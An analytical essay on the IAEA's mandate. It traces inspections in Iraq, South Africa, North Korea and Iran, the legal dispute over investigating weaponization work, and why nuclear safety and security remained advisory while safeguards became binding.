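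The IAEA's Board of Governors kept the Iraq inspections separate from routine safeguards. A former official interviewed in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series by the American national laboratory PNNL, recalls the Board insisting that the Iraq mission was "not safeguards". Swabs that pick up traces of nuclear material had worked well in Iraq, but the Secretariat had to run field trials elsewhere before the Board would accept them for routine use.

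The staff did not try to keep the wider role either. In Libya, which gave up a secret nuclear programme in 2003, inspectors found missile factories with furnaces that could have been adapted to cast uranium for a bomb. The safeguards department soon dropped the factories from its inspection list because they processed no nuclear material, which Kelley considers a mistake. The decision also shows that staff limited themselves to nuclear material out of habit, even when a government had let them go further.

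The Action Team could examine explosives, machine tools and trade, but only for their use in nuclear weapons, while UNSCOM dealt with the other weapons. The Council had replaced a limit based on nuclear material with one based on purpose. This opened far more of Iraqi industry to inspection, and the inspectors had to judge for themselves which factories mattered.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

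Iraq restricted the inspections in August 1998. In December the IAEA withdrew its staff before American and British air strikes. According to a document published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organization, it did so because UNSCOM was leaving and the IAEA team depended on UNSCOM's logistics. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution, 1441, while the United States was preparing to invade.

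This time Iraq opened every site the inspectors asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes. By 17 March 2003, teams averaging 14 people had carried out 237 inspections at some 148 locations, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). But of 17 people the inspectors chose to interview, only two agreed to talk in private without a tape recorder.

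The inspectors checked the main claims that Iraq had restarted its programme:

- **Uranium from Niger.** Papers describing a sale to Iraq between 1999 and 2001 were forgeries.
- **Aluminium tubes.** Iraq said it wanted these for rockets, and inspectors found no evidence that it intended them for centrifuges.
- **Magnets.** None of those that Iraq had declared could go directly into a centrifuge bearing.

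The agency found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived weapons programme, but said it needed another two to three months to give the Council credible assurance. On 17 March it withdrew its staff because an attack was imminent. American-led teams searched Iraq after the invasion, and Baute wrote in 2004 that they had found nothing that contradicted the agency's assessment.

Iraq cooperated far more than it had in 1991, probably in large part because it was threatened with invasion. The threat did not lead the inspectors to report what the governments behind it wanted to hear, even though the Action Team had relied heavily on American staff and intelligence. Baute credits this independence to the agency's 137 member states, which kept it at a distance from any single government's agenda. But the agency had no control over when the governments threatening Iraq would invade, and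 they could do so before the inspectors had finished.

### South Africa and North Korea

Two other countries raised the same problem as Iraq, which might otherwise have remained a special case. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of running enrichment plants outside safeguards. Confirming that the declared uranium was present would not show whether South Africa had declared all its uranium, so in September the IAEA's General Conference asked the Director General to verify that the inventory was complete.

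South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. They investigated a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad where people serviced vehicles, and an abandoned nuclear test building just outside the fence of the Pelindaba research site. Their questions contributed to the government's decision in 1993 to disclose a former weapons programme. The programme had built and dismantled six weapons, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, or seven explosive devices, according to Kelley. The government invited the agency to check the programme too, but excluded foreign suppliers and military delivery systems from the inquiry.

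Investigating the weapons work took about 30 person-days in the field, while accounting for the uranium took hundreds. The agency finished verifying South Africa's initial declaration by 1995, but did not reach the broader conclusion until 2010. With the government's help, inspectors could investigate weapons work without a Security Council resolution or a threat of force.

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The country declared less than 100 grams of separated plutonium, all from a single processing run, but the agency's samples pointed to several runs. American satellite images showed what looked like two disguised waste stores nearby, and in 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of them. Unlike Iraq's secret plants, this discrepancy came to light under an ordinary safeguards agreement, with the help of new sampling methods and another government's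 intelligence. That November the Secretariat presented Programme 93+2, its plan to make the search for undeclared material a regular part of safeguards. The plan led to the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997.

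## Weapons work without nuclear material: the dispute over Iran

During negotiations on the Additional Protocol, the Secretariat proposed that states declare weaponization work as well as nuclear plants. Governments left weaponization work out of the final text, according to *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015). Within a decade the agency had over a thousand pages of documents about such work in Iran, and its members disagreed about whether it had the authority to investigate.

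### Bomb work that leaves nothing to count

An implosion bomb uses ordinary explosives to crush a core of uranium or plutonium. Its designers need precise detonators, tests of how metals behave under shock, computer models, firing electronics and a casing that fits on a missile. They can do most of this work with other metals in place of the uranium or plutonium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) lists the agency's suspicions about Iran in twelve areas, and only one of them was about obtaining nuclear material.

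The legal test in INFCIRC/153 is whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to explosives. A government could finish a bomb design and inspectors would still find all its declared uranium in place. The design work might breach the ban on manufacture in Article II of the NPT, but the treaty does not define where manufacture begins and sets up no inspections to check whether it has begun.

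Much of the equipment also has non-nuclear uses. Oil companies use fast detonators in deep wells, and armies model explosions to design conventional shells. An inspector who finds a high-speed camera therefore has to judge what it was for, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity whatever its owner intends.

### Whether the agency may investigate

Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, made the best-known case against the agency in a 2012 post, *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate*. His main evidence is the "exclusive purpose" clause, which Iran's safeguards agreement takes from INFCIRC/153. In Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013), he added that the Board had described the purpose the same way in 1995. He concluded that the mandate does not extend to research on warheads.

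Two other points support the narrow reading. Governments considered requiring states to declare weaponization but decided against it. Iran has never brought its Additional Protocol into force, so the agency's powers there come only from the older agreement. In New Paradigms Forum's *IAEA Legal Standards*, a published debate on the question, the side arguing against the agency used this second point to argue that the agency could not check whether Iran's declarations were complete.

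The agency's defenders first argue that it may check whether a state's declaration is complete. Hibbs (2020), in *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom*, cites the Board's position of February 1992 that comprehensive agreements cover undeclared as well as declared material. The Board took that position five years before the Additional Protocol existed, so it did not depend on the protocol. The agreement's wording also supports the Board, because it applies safeguards to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities.

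Evidence of weapons work bears on whether undeclared material exists, because a state that is testing bomb components presumably has, or wants, nuclear material for the core. In 2011 the agency told the Board that it looked for signs of weaponization in every state with a comprehensive agreement. This reasoning is a good answer to Joyner, because the "exclusive purpose" clause limits what the agency is trying to find out, while his argument needs it to limit the evidence as well. Similarly, a tax inspector has no authority over yachts but may ask how someone with a small declared income came to own one.

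But the argument has no obvious limit. Questions about casting uranium metal bear directly on undeclared uranium, while questions about a missile warhead's fuse bear on it only indirectly, because work on a fuse suggests that someone expected to have a bomb. The authority to ask also doesn't settle what a state must do in response. When the United States accused Iran of "serious non-compliance" in March 2011, it claimed that the agency had legal authority "to request cooperation", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). That claim does not show that Iran had to open a military workshop that had never held uranium.

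The drafting history is harder to interpret. A former Western diplomat told Hibbs that weaponization had "long been a grey area" and compared it with tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some weapons. Governments also chose not to require states to report tritium production, but he thought it absurd to conclude that the agency could not pursue an allegation about it. He has a point, since leaving a reporting duty out of a new agreement does not cancel powers under an old one. But the omission does show that governments were unwilling to make weaponization a routine subject of inspection. A reply to Joyner from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, goes too far in calling arguments like his "patently false".

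The agency also drew authority from a series of requests by governments. In February 2006 the Board asked Iran for access to people, purchasing records, dual-use equipment and some military workshops. The Board acknowledged in its resolution that these measures would "extend beyond the formal requirements" of both the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The Board cannot rewrite a state's agreement, so Iran was not obliged to comply with the request until the Security Council made it binding on 31 July 2006. In 2010 the Council required Iran to provide access to every site, document and person the agency asked for.

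The Security Council's resolutions were by far the strongest legal basis for inspecting weapons work itself, and they applied only to Iran. The safeguards agreement supports a narrower inquiry, in which inspectors use evidence about weapons to investigate questions about nuclear material.

### The 2011 annex and the building at Parchin

The thousand pages, which the agency learned of in 2005, came from a single government that it has not named. They described uranium chemistry, explosives tests and the redesign of a missile's nose to carry a new payload. Iran answered with a 117-page assessment in May 2008, confirming some of the names, places and organizations but calling the documents forged.

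ElBaradei, Director General until 2009, resisted pressure from Western governments and some of his staff to put the evidence formally before the Board. His successor, Yukiya Amano, did so in November 2011, in an annex on "possible military dimensions". By then the agency also had satellite images, information from more than ten governments, and its own interviews, including one with a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. It judged the information "overall, credible". It believed that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might still be going on.

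Russia objected that publishing the allegations would make them harder to resolve, because admitting them would be too damaging for Iran's leaders. The next two years gave this view some support. The agency and Iran held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without even agreeing on how to proceed.

The agency particularly wanted to see a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Governments had told it that Iran installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000 to contain test explosions, then put up the building around the cylinder. The agency asked for access in February 2012 and got it in September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground over a wide area.

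The visit took place under a separate arrangement between Iran and the agency, which covered one location and allowed visual observation and environmental sampling. Amano and his head of safeguards went inside on 20 September 2015. They found no cylinder but saw an incomplete ventilation system and signs of recent refurbishment. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reported that the samples contained no trace of such chemicals, which counted against Iran's account. They did contain two particles of what seemed to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

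Swabbing for uranium, the agency's best tool, was of little use at Parchin because the suspected tests might have used none. The most useful laboratory result from the site was therefore about explosives. The agency also had no quick way to get in. In this case, the limit to nuclear material kept the inspectors' role narrow and also made them less able to settle a question that the Security Council had told Iran to answer.

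### The decision to close the file

The 2015 visit was part of a road map that Iran and the agency signed on 14 July 2015, the same day that Iran and six powers concluded the Iran nuclear deal (formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action). The road map set dates for Iran's written explanations, the agency's questions, expert meetings and a final assessment by 15 December. Iran could meet every deadline without giving a convincing answer, and it largely did so.

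In discussions of dual-use work, Iran said it had developed fast detonators to prevent accidents, and listed five accidents as evidence. The agency found that these accidents did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. Iran then listed six more, at least one of which did not seem to involve a detonator. When the agency asked about computer models of explosions, Iran replied that the work had conventional military uses and that it was not in a position to discuss them. Iran may have been hiding weapons research, but a state with only conventional military secrets could give the same answer. In three of the twelve areas, the agency had received no new information since 2011.

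The agency's findings were still fairly firm:

- **Before the end of 2003**, Iran made a coordinated effort that included a range of work relevant to a nuclear explosive.
- **After 2003**, some activities took place outside any coordinated effort, including computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009.
- **After 2009**, the agency had no credible sign of such work.

The IAEA judged that none of this work went beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. It also found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Any amount available to the weapons programme would have been small enough to fall within the measurement error in Iran's nuclear material accounts.

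The agency had judged weapons research in a state where it had found no diversion of nuclear material, which went further than the safeguards agreement alone would clearly support. By then, though, the Security Council had told Iran to cooperate on all outstanding issues, and Iran had agreed to the assessment. The World Nuclear News report *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* describes how the Board met in December and adopted a resolution on Amano's findings that closed its consideration of the item. The Board did not declare Iran's explanations true or penalize Iran for the false ones. The governments that had just negotiated the deal wanted to start carrying it out.

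### Section T

The deal also filled part of the gap in the law. In Section T of its Annex I, Iran promised not to do certain weapons work, even if it involved no nuclear material. Iran would not simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers or develop explosively driven neutron sources. It also would not develop certain detonation and measuring systems suited to a bomb unless a joint commission of the parties approved them for another purpose.

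In other parts of the deal, Iran accepted declarations, monitoring or access for inspectors. Section T has no such provisions for most of the work it bans, and the parties soon disagreed about who should check compliance. In September 2017 Amano said publicly that the agency's tools for this section were limited. Russia maintained that checking Section T was outside the agency's mandate, while the United States wanted the agency to check it.

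The American position had better support in the texts. In the resolution endorsing the deal, the Security Council asked the agency to verify Iran's nuclear-related commitments, and a promise not to model nuclear explosions is surely one of those. But the negotiators widened what the agency had to verify without giving inspectors the access they needed, such as a list of laboratories to visit or an agreed way to examine a computer.

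According to Hibbs, the parties also wrote into the deal, at Russia's insistence, that none of its provisions should set a precedent for any other state. Some Western governments hoped to turn parts of the deal into a general standard, but Section T remained a commitment by Iran alone, in an agreement that the United States left in 2018.

### Back to uranium

The inquiry resumed because Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's past nuclear work from a site in Tehran in 2018. The agency used information from the archive to request a visit to Turquzabad, an area of warehouses in the city's suburbs. Iran, which was then applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, agreed. In February 2019 inspectors took six samples at the site, which Iran had never declared, and the samples contained particles of processed uranium.

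The particles changed the legal argument because undeclared uranium is at the centre of any safeguards agreement, whereas Iran could dismiss the archive as an enemy's forgery and say that old warhead drawings were none of the agency's business. Russia complained that the agency was singling Iran out and that the matter was not urgent, but according to Hibbs, it did not explicitly challenge the agency's legal authority to make such judgments.

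In 2020 inspectors found man-made uranium particles at two more sites, Varamin and Marivan. A fourth, Lavisan-Shian, had been cleared too thoroughly to sample. Iran's explanations did not satisfy the agency, and in June 2024 the Board censured Iran by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. That November the Board asked Grossi, Director General since 2019, for a full assessment of the "possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material". His report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), quotes the request at the start.

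Grossi delivered the assessment, document GOV/2025/25, on 31 May 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) summarize it in detail in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. They are severe critics of Iran and thought the agency should have gone further.

| Site | What the agency believed Iran did there | What its inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Made neutron sources for weapons tests from natural uranium in 2003 | No samples, because Iran had cleared the site |
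| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant for converting uranium | Uranium particles |
| Marivan | Carried out explosive tests, four of them with full-scale implosion systems | Uranium particles |
| Turquzabad | Stored equipment and nuclear material from the old programme | Uranium particles |

The agency concluded that the first three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also re-examined an old discrepancy at a Tehran laboratory, where in 2011 it had measured some uranium at 19.8 kg below the declared 270.7 kg. In 2014 it had judged the difference to be within measurement error. It now believed that Iran had made about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal there and used some of it for the neutron sources, but it could not say where the rest had gone.

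Ten kilograms is a thousandth of a significant quantity of natural uranium. Nobody could make a bomb from it, and in most countries a discrepancy of that size would probably not reach the Board. The inspectors pursued it in Iran for years because they had evidence of weapons work and thought the uranium was for that work. They had the legal authority to do so because uranium was involved.

### The finding of June 2025

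On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in 20 years. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports 19 votes in favour and 11 abstentions, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso against. Paraguay and Venezuela, the other two of the 35 members, did not take part. Iran immediately announced that it would build another enrichment plant, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

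The Board tied its main findings to nuclear material. In its 2025 resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (also the title of Grossi's report), the Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. It found separately that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It did not find that Iran had breached its agreement by designing a weapon.

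The Board noted that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It left out Marivan, where the agency believed Iran had tested full-scale implosion systems. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency thought Iran had planned a test there with uranium in the core, but did not know whether it had taken place. The Board probably omitted Marivan because the agency could not tie the explosions there to undeclared material. Grossi was less exact in his speech that week, the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, and listed Marivan among the undeclared sites instead of Lavisan-Shian.

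One paragraph of the resolution used a broader standard. Relying on a provision of the Statute, the Board found that Grossi's inability to assure it that Iran's nuclear programme was "exclusively peaceful" raised questions within the Security Council's competence. A programme can fail that test without any material going missing, so the test comes closer than the diversion test to judging a country's intentions. The Board left the decision on peace and security to the Council.

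Iran objected to almost all of this. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it argued that the Board had closed these matters in 2015, that the evidence came from Israel, and that saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites. But closing an agenda item in 2015 could hardly settle the origin of particles that inspectors first collected in 2019. Iran had a better complaint about Lavisan-Shian and Marivan, which the agency had already listed as no longer outstanding. The agency replied that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved", a distinction that leaves a state unsure when an inquiry has ended. Iran also said it had not heard the claim about neutron sources before.

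The Board delayed its formal report to the Security Council for fifteen months. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to send the report, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

### Who widened the inquiry

Some evidence points to mission creep by staff. The Secretariat wanted the Additional Protocol to cover weaponization and failed to get this, but by 2011 it was looking for signs of weaponization in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It also wrote the request for wider access in Iran, since the Board's February 2006 wording about measures beyond the formal requirements came directly from an agency report. The staff had unusual freedom in presenting such cases. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that no rules set the form or scope of non-compliance reports,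 so the Secretariat had to decide both itself.

But the staff could not have taken the inquiry far without governments. They asked for more access because they thought their existing powers were too weak, and the Security Council made the request binding. Governments supplied most of the evidence about weapons work, and Western members pressed for its publication while ElBaradei held back. The inquiry was therefore directed mainly by member states, acting by majority, since Russia and China voted against the resolutions of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

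Much of the inquiry was also a fair reading of the original mandate. The agency could properly treat weapons work as evidence about hidden uranium, and after 2019 it had uranium particles to justify its questions. The 2015 assessment is harder to defend on that basis, because much of it examined detonators, computer models and missile parts as subjects in themselves rather than as evidence about uranium. For that work the agency needed, and had, the Security Council's backing and Iran's agreement to the road map.

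Even at its widest, the inquiry covered only nuclear weapons. The agency did not use its access to Parchin to investigate Iran's conventional arms, and when Iran refused to discuss them, the agency usually dropped the subject. The governments on the Board controlled the length of the inquiry more than the inspectors did. They closed it in 2015, when they had a nuclear deal to protect. Little of that deal was left by 2024, when they asked for a new assessment.

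## Why nuclear safety and security stayed advisory

The IAEA also works on nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents, and nuclear security, which means preventing theft and sabotage. In both fields it writes guidance and sends experts to governments that invite them, but it can't insist on visiting a plant. Governments gave the agency stronger inspection powers after Iraq's unfinished bomb programme was discovered, but none after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which did far more visible harm. Safety and security have the same Board, Director General and member states as safeguards, so something other than the institution must explain the difference.

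### How the advisory system works

The Statute authorizes the agency to write safety standards, but each government decides whether to adopt them. In a 1983 survey, only nine countries said they had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement, and three of them had no working nuclear power plant. Nineteen others used the standards as reference material, and two didn't use them at all. These figures come from GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a 1988 report by the US Congress's auditors.

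The agency has also sent Operational Safety Review Teams to power plants since the early 1980s. A team of ten or more specialists, many of them managers from plants abroad, spends about three weeks comparing a plant's maintenance, training and emergency planning with good practice elsewhere. In the early years the team's report was confidential, and nobody had to act on it. The host government also chose which reactor the team reviewed. By September 1991 the teams had reviewed 61 of the world's 412 operating reactors, but they had reviewed only 13 of the 61 Soviet-designed reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991). Other missions now review national regulators, also by invitation.

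The main treaty is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in June 1994 and which had 95 parties by April 2026, according to NTI. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must maintain a regulator and a licensing system, assess the safety of its plants and prepare for emergencies, all through its own law. Every three years it reports on how it has done this. The other parties read the report, send questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting, but they don't visit the plants.

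The agency has described this peer review as the convention's "main innovative and dynamic element". Most of the parties that answered a survey for GAO's 2010 report *Nuclear Safety* thought the convention useful, especially the duties to set up an independent regulator and to write the national report. They were judging a process they run themselves, so their approval is weak evidence that it makes reactors safer. It also took more than 20 years for all the parties to make their national reports public, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*.

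### After Chernobyl

The Soviet Union took two days to notify the IAEA officially of the Chernobyl accident, and by then radiation had spread over much of Europe. At a special session that year, Belgium, about 2,000 km from the reactor, called for common safety criteria for all nuclear facilities, according to the IAEA's record. Some governments also wanted international inspections. Agency officials and members discussed smaller steps, such as a duty to accept a review team whenever the agency asked, or reports to the Board when a plant ignored a team's advice.

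Within six months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had agreed on two binding treaties, one on early notification of an accident and one on assistance after it. Neither covers how anyone runs a reactor. Even on notification, most of the nuclear-weapon states resisted any duty to disclose minor accidents involving their weapons.

The United States led the case against binding standards and inspections. GAO lists its main objections:

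- Safety regulation was a matter of national sovereignty. The American ambassador to the agency called it a "jealously guarded" prerogative.
- Inspectors would need expertise in many reactor designs, and the State Department expected them to cost more than safeguards inspectors.
- Governments would settle on the "lowest common denominator".

The last objection is weak, since an international minimum does not stop a country from setting stricter rules at home. Inspections would have cost money, but sovereignty was the serious obstacle. The agency spent $38 million in 1986 on safeguards at some 900 facilities and other locations, and its officials believed that safety inspections would cost a small fraction of what it took to build and run the world's 396 power reactors.

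A second opportunity to make safety standards mandatory came in 1991, when the Soviet bloc had collapsed and its older reactors alarmed the rest of Europe. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, said more people were asking whether some standards should become mandatory, and his head of nuclear safety thought review teams could check compliance. GAO recommended that the United States reconsider its opposition. The result was the 1994 convention, which made general duties binding but left inspection to national regulators.

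### After Fukushima

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, Director General Amano proposed that the agency review one in ten nuclear power plants, chosen at random, over about three years. Every member state would see the results, and later missions would check whether the plants had followed the advice. Governments would consent in advance, so no one would have to amend a treaty. According to the IAEA (2011), his proposals "enjoyed broad support" at that month's ministerial conference.

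The plan was modest. With about 440 reactors in the world, it meant some 15 reviews a year, roughly twice the pace of 1991, and an average reactor would have had one review every 30 years. It still proved too much. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) compares successive drafts of what became the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety:

| Earlier proposal | By the draft of 29 August 2011 |
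|---|---|
| Review 10% of reactors in three years, possibly chosen at random | Dropped |
| Countries "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" | Countries are "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them |
| Each country with nuclear power hosts at least one operational safety mission in three years | The same, with the word "voluntarily" added |

The United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed mandatory outside inspections. France, Germany, Switzerland, Canada and others wanted stronger measures, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*, but joined the consensus when the agency's members adopted the voluntary plan in September. One Western diplomat told Reuters that governments were losing interest as memories of the Fukushima accident faded.

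More reviews may not have prevented the Fukushima accident. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, told The Moscow Times (*Kremlin to Push Nuke Rules at G8*, 2011) that the IAEA and others had reviewed the site several times, yet its emergency plan was "completely inadequate". A team that can only advise may miss a weakness, or find it and fail to get it fixed. Bunn's example is therefore as much an argument for stronger powers as a reason to doubt reviews.

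In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, to require that new plants be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Existing plants would have had to move towards the same goal, but the amendment would not have created any inspectors. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. The amendment would have needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties and would have bound only those that ratified it, so neighbouring countries could have had different rules. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains much of the Swiss wording but has no legal force and calls only for "reasonably practicable" improvements to existing plants.

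### Security

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, sets levels of protection for civilian material in international transport and requires its parties to make stealing it a crime. In July 2005 the parties agreed to extend it to nuclear plants, to material in domestic use or storage, and to sabotage. Two-thirds of them took almost eleven years to ratify the amendment, which came into force in May 2016. Parties must tell the IAEA about their laws, but neither version provides for outside inspectors to check the fences and guards.

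Nuclear security also had a shock when the attacks of 11 September 2001 raised the fear that terrorists would steal material for a bomb or crash a plane into a reactor. In 2002 the agency's Board approved a programme of work on nuclear security and a Nuclear Security Fund to support it, which depends on voluntary contributions. Donors often specify what their money is for, so they influence which work gets done. The agency's security missions, like its safety missions, take place at a government's invitation, and their reports are confidential.

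### Why only safeguards got inspectors

Nuclear safety may have stayed advisory because a reactor accident mainly hurts the country that owns the reactor, while a bomb threatens other countries. The recorded costs of Chernobyl fit this common explanation. By the end of 1989 the Soviet Union had spent about $5.6 billion on the clean-up, evacuation and a shelter over the reactor. The four foreign governments for which GAO gives figures had paid their farmers about $190 million in all. The explanation doesn't work for security, because thieves could take plutonium from a badly guarded store in one country and use it in another.

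A better explanation for why safety and security stayed advisory is that governments have less reason to cheat on them than on safeguards. Safeguards exist because a government may itself be diverting nuclear material, so other countries can't rely on its own inspectors. No government wants its reactor to melt down or its plutonium to go missing. Advice can help a government that is careless or short of money, but it is useless against one that is hiding a bomb programme. The explanation isn't perfect, because governments sometimes hide safety problems too. The Soviet Union delayed disclosing the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and a government that needs the electricity has a motive to play down the risks of an old reactor.

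The most powerful states also had different interests in safety and security than in safeguards. The NPT spares the five nuclear-weapon states compulsory inspections. Safety inspectors would have spent most of their time in those states, which had 245 of the 412 reactors operating in mid-1991. Security inspectors would also have worked mainly there, since the same states hold most of the world's weapon-usable material. Russia did propose binding safety rules in 2011, and France called for mandatory inspections. But the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted the NPT together, and no such partnership formed to support a safety inspectorate.

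The existence of national regulators is a weaker explanation than the kind of decision inspectors have to make, because safeguards also build on national systems. A safeguards inspector compares a count with a ledger, while a safety inspector has to judge whether, for example, a sea wall is high enough. If it isn't, someone has to pay for a higher one or close the plant. GAO expected that strict application of the agency's safety principles would shut some of the older Soviet-designed reactors. Safety has no equivalent of the significant quantity, so governments could not predict how much an inspectorate would demand of them.

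Secrecy is a good explanation for why security stayed advisory, since a list of weak points would help a thief or saboteur. It is a less convincing explanation for safety, because governments already trust safeguards inspectors with commercial secrets and now publish their national safety reports. Liability probably mattered even less. A government might fear that a critical inspection report would help people sue, but governments' public objections were mostly about sovereignty and cost.

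Finally, safety and security have no counterpart to the inspection duty in Article III of the NPT. This mostly restates the question, because governments could have written such a duty in 1994 or 2005. Binding rules alone did not bring inspection either. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to protect its nuclear material effectively, but it created no inspectorate. The missing duty mattered most after a crisis. The agency could build on existing safeguards agreements after Iraq, whereas governments would have had to negotiate a right of inspection from nothing after Chernobyl.

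Safeguards became binding while safety and security stayed advisory mainly for two reasons. States wanted inspectors because they distrusted the governments being inspected, and exempting the nuclear-weapon states removed the most likely source of a veto.

Conditions in 1986 favoured mission creep from safeguards into safety. Safeguards inspectors already had access to reactors across the world, and the manager of the safety review programme thought the agency might end up diverting some of them to safety work. Blix was open to binding rules, and the public was frightened. But the inspectors' mandate did not widen, because governments that were content to have their plutonium counted refused to let the agency judge how they ran their reactors.

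### Ukraine, Barakah and Iran

Since 2022 the agency's safety role has grown without a new treaty. Its staff have been at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since 1 September 2022, and it has also stationed teams at the other Ukrainian plants affected by the war. *На ЗАЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ* (Karpenko, 2026), a Russian state media report, describes the arrival in November 2026 of the 37th Zaporizhzhia team, four specialists whom Russian soldiers and police guarded on the journey.

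A resident team can report what it sees and hears. When a drone hit the structure over the destroyed Chernobyl reactor in February 2025, IAEA staff heard the explosion at 1:50 a.m. and saw smoke from their dormitory. The agency published their account the same day in *Update 275* (2025). In peacetime, the agency mostly passes on accident information that the country concerned has approved. Amano had asked in 2011 for the agency to have a larger role in analysing accidents as they unfold, and in Ukraine it gained something close to that role by having staff on site.

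The agency's work then spread beyond the reactors to their power supply. Even a shut-down reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel, and a secure supply from the grid is one of the seven safety "pillars" that Grossi set out for wartime. In December 2025 an agency team examined more than ten electrical substations across Ukraine, according to the IAEA's *Update 331*. By February 2026 the agency had negotiated five local ceasefires between Russia and Ukraine, the latest to let crews restore back-up power to Zaporizhzhia, according to the IAEA's *Update 342* (2026). In June it monitored mine clearance before repairs to another line, according to Xinhua's *IAEA oversees mine-clearing ahead of power line repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

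The safety review missions designed in 1982 were not meant to deal with truces and minefields. This looks like mission creep, although each step has a clear connection to cooling the fuel, and both governments had to agree before any repair crew could work. The agency has also held back from saying who is responsible for strikes on Zaporizhzhia, although Russia has pressed it to blame Ukraine. Grossi said in November 2026 that his staff were observers and not "political analysts", and could speak only about what they could check independently, according to Kommersant's *Гросси объяснил отказ МАГАТЭ называть ответственных за удары по Запорожской АЭС* (2026). His reason is sound, but the agency also has a practical one, since its teams depend on both sides for access and safe passage.

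Events in the Gulf show how much this role depends on a willing host. On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to use diesel generators. Grossi visited within weeks and told the Board that the plant's staff had handled the emergency well, using training from the agency. He called attacks on nuclear facilities "taboo", but he had no power to punish one.

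The agency had far less information in Iran. After military strikes began there in early 2026, its emergency centre in Vienna tried to contact the Iranian nuclear regulator and got no reply, Grossi told the Board on 2 March (IAEA, 2026). He warned that a release of radiation could force the evacuation of large areas, but he had to rely on readings from neighbouring countries for evidence that no release had happened. The agency can warn the public about any plant in the world, but it can keep a team at Zaporizhzhia only as long as Russia and Ukraine let replacement teams in.

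## How inspections depend on state consent

Safeguards are compulsory for a state that has accepted them, but inspectors still need its government to issue visas, open gates and answer letters. A government can refuse at six points between joining the NPT and leaving it. Some of these refusals are lawful and others break an agreement, but all of them keep inspectors out.

| Point of refusal | What a state may lawfully do | What it may not do |
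|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT | Stay out | Join and then refuse a safeguards agreement |
| Additional Protocol | Decline it | Ignore it once it is in force |
| Named inspectors | Reject individuals | Reject so many that inspections cannot go ahead |
| Visas and entry | Insist on the agreed notice and send escorts | Keep out inspectors it has accepted |
| Questions and extra access | Dispute the need for them | Refuse a step the Board has called "essential and urgent" |
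| Leaving the NPT | Withdraw on three months' notice | Cancel its responsibility for earlier breaches |

### Joining, and accepting extra duties

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allows states 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. For most of that time it ran a reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium for weapons, and the agency had no way to make it bring the agreement into force sooner.

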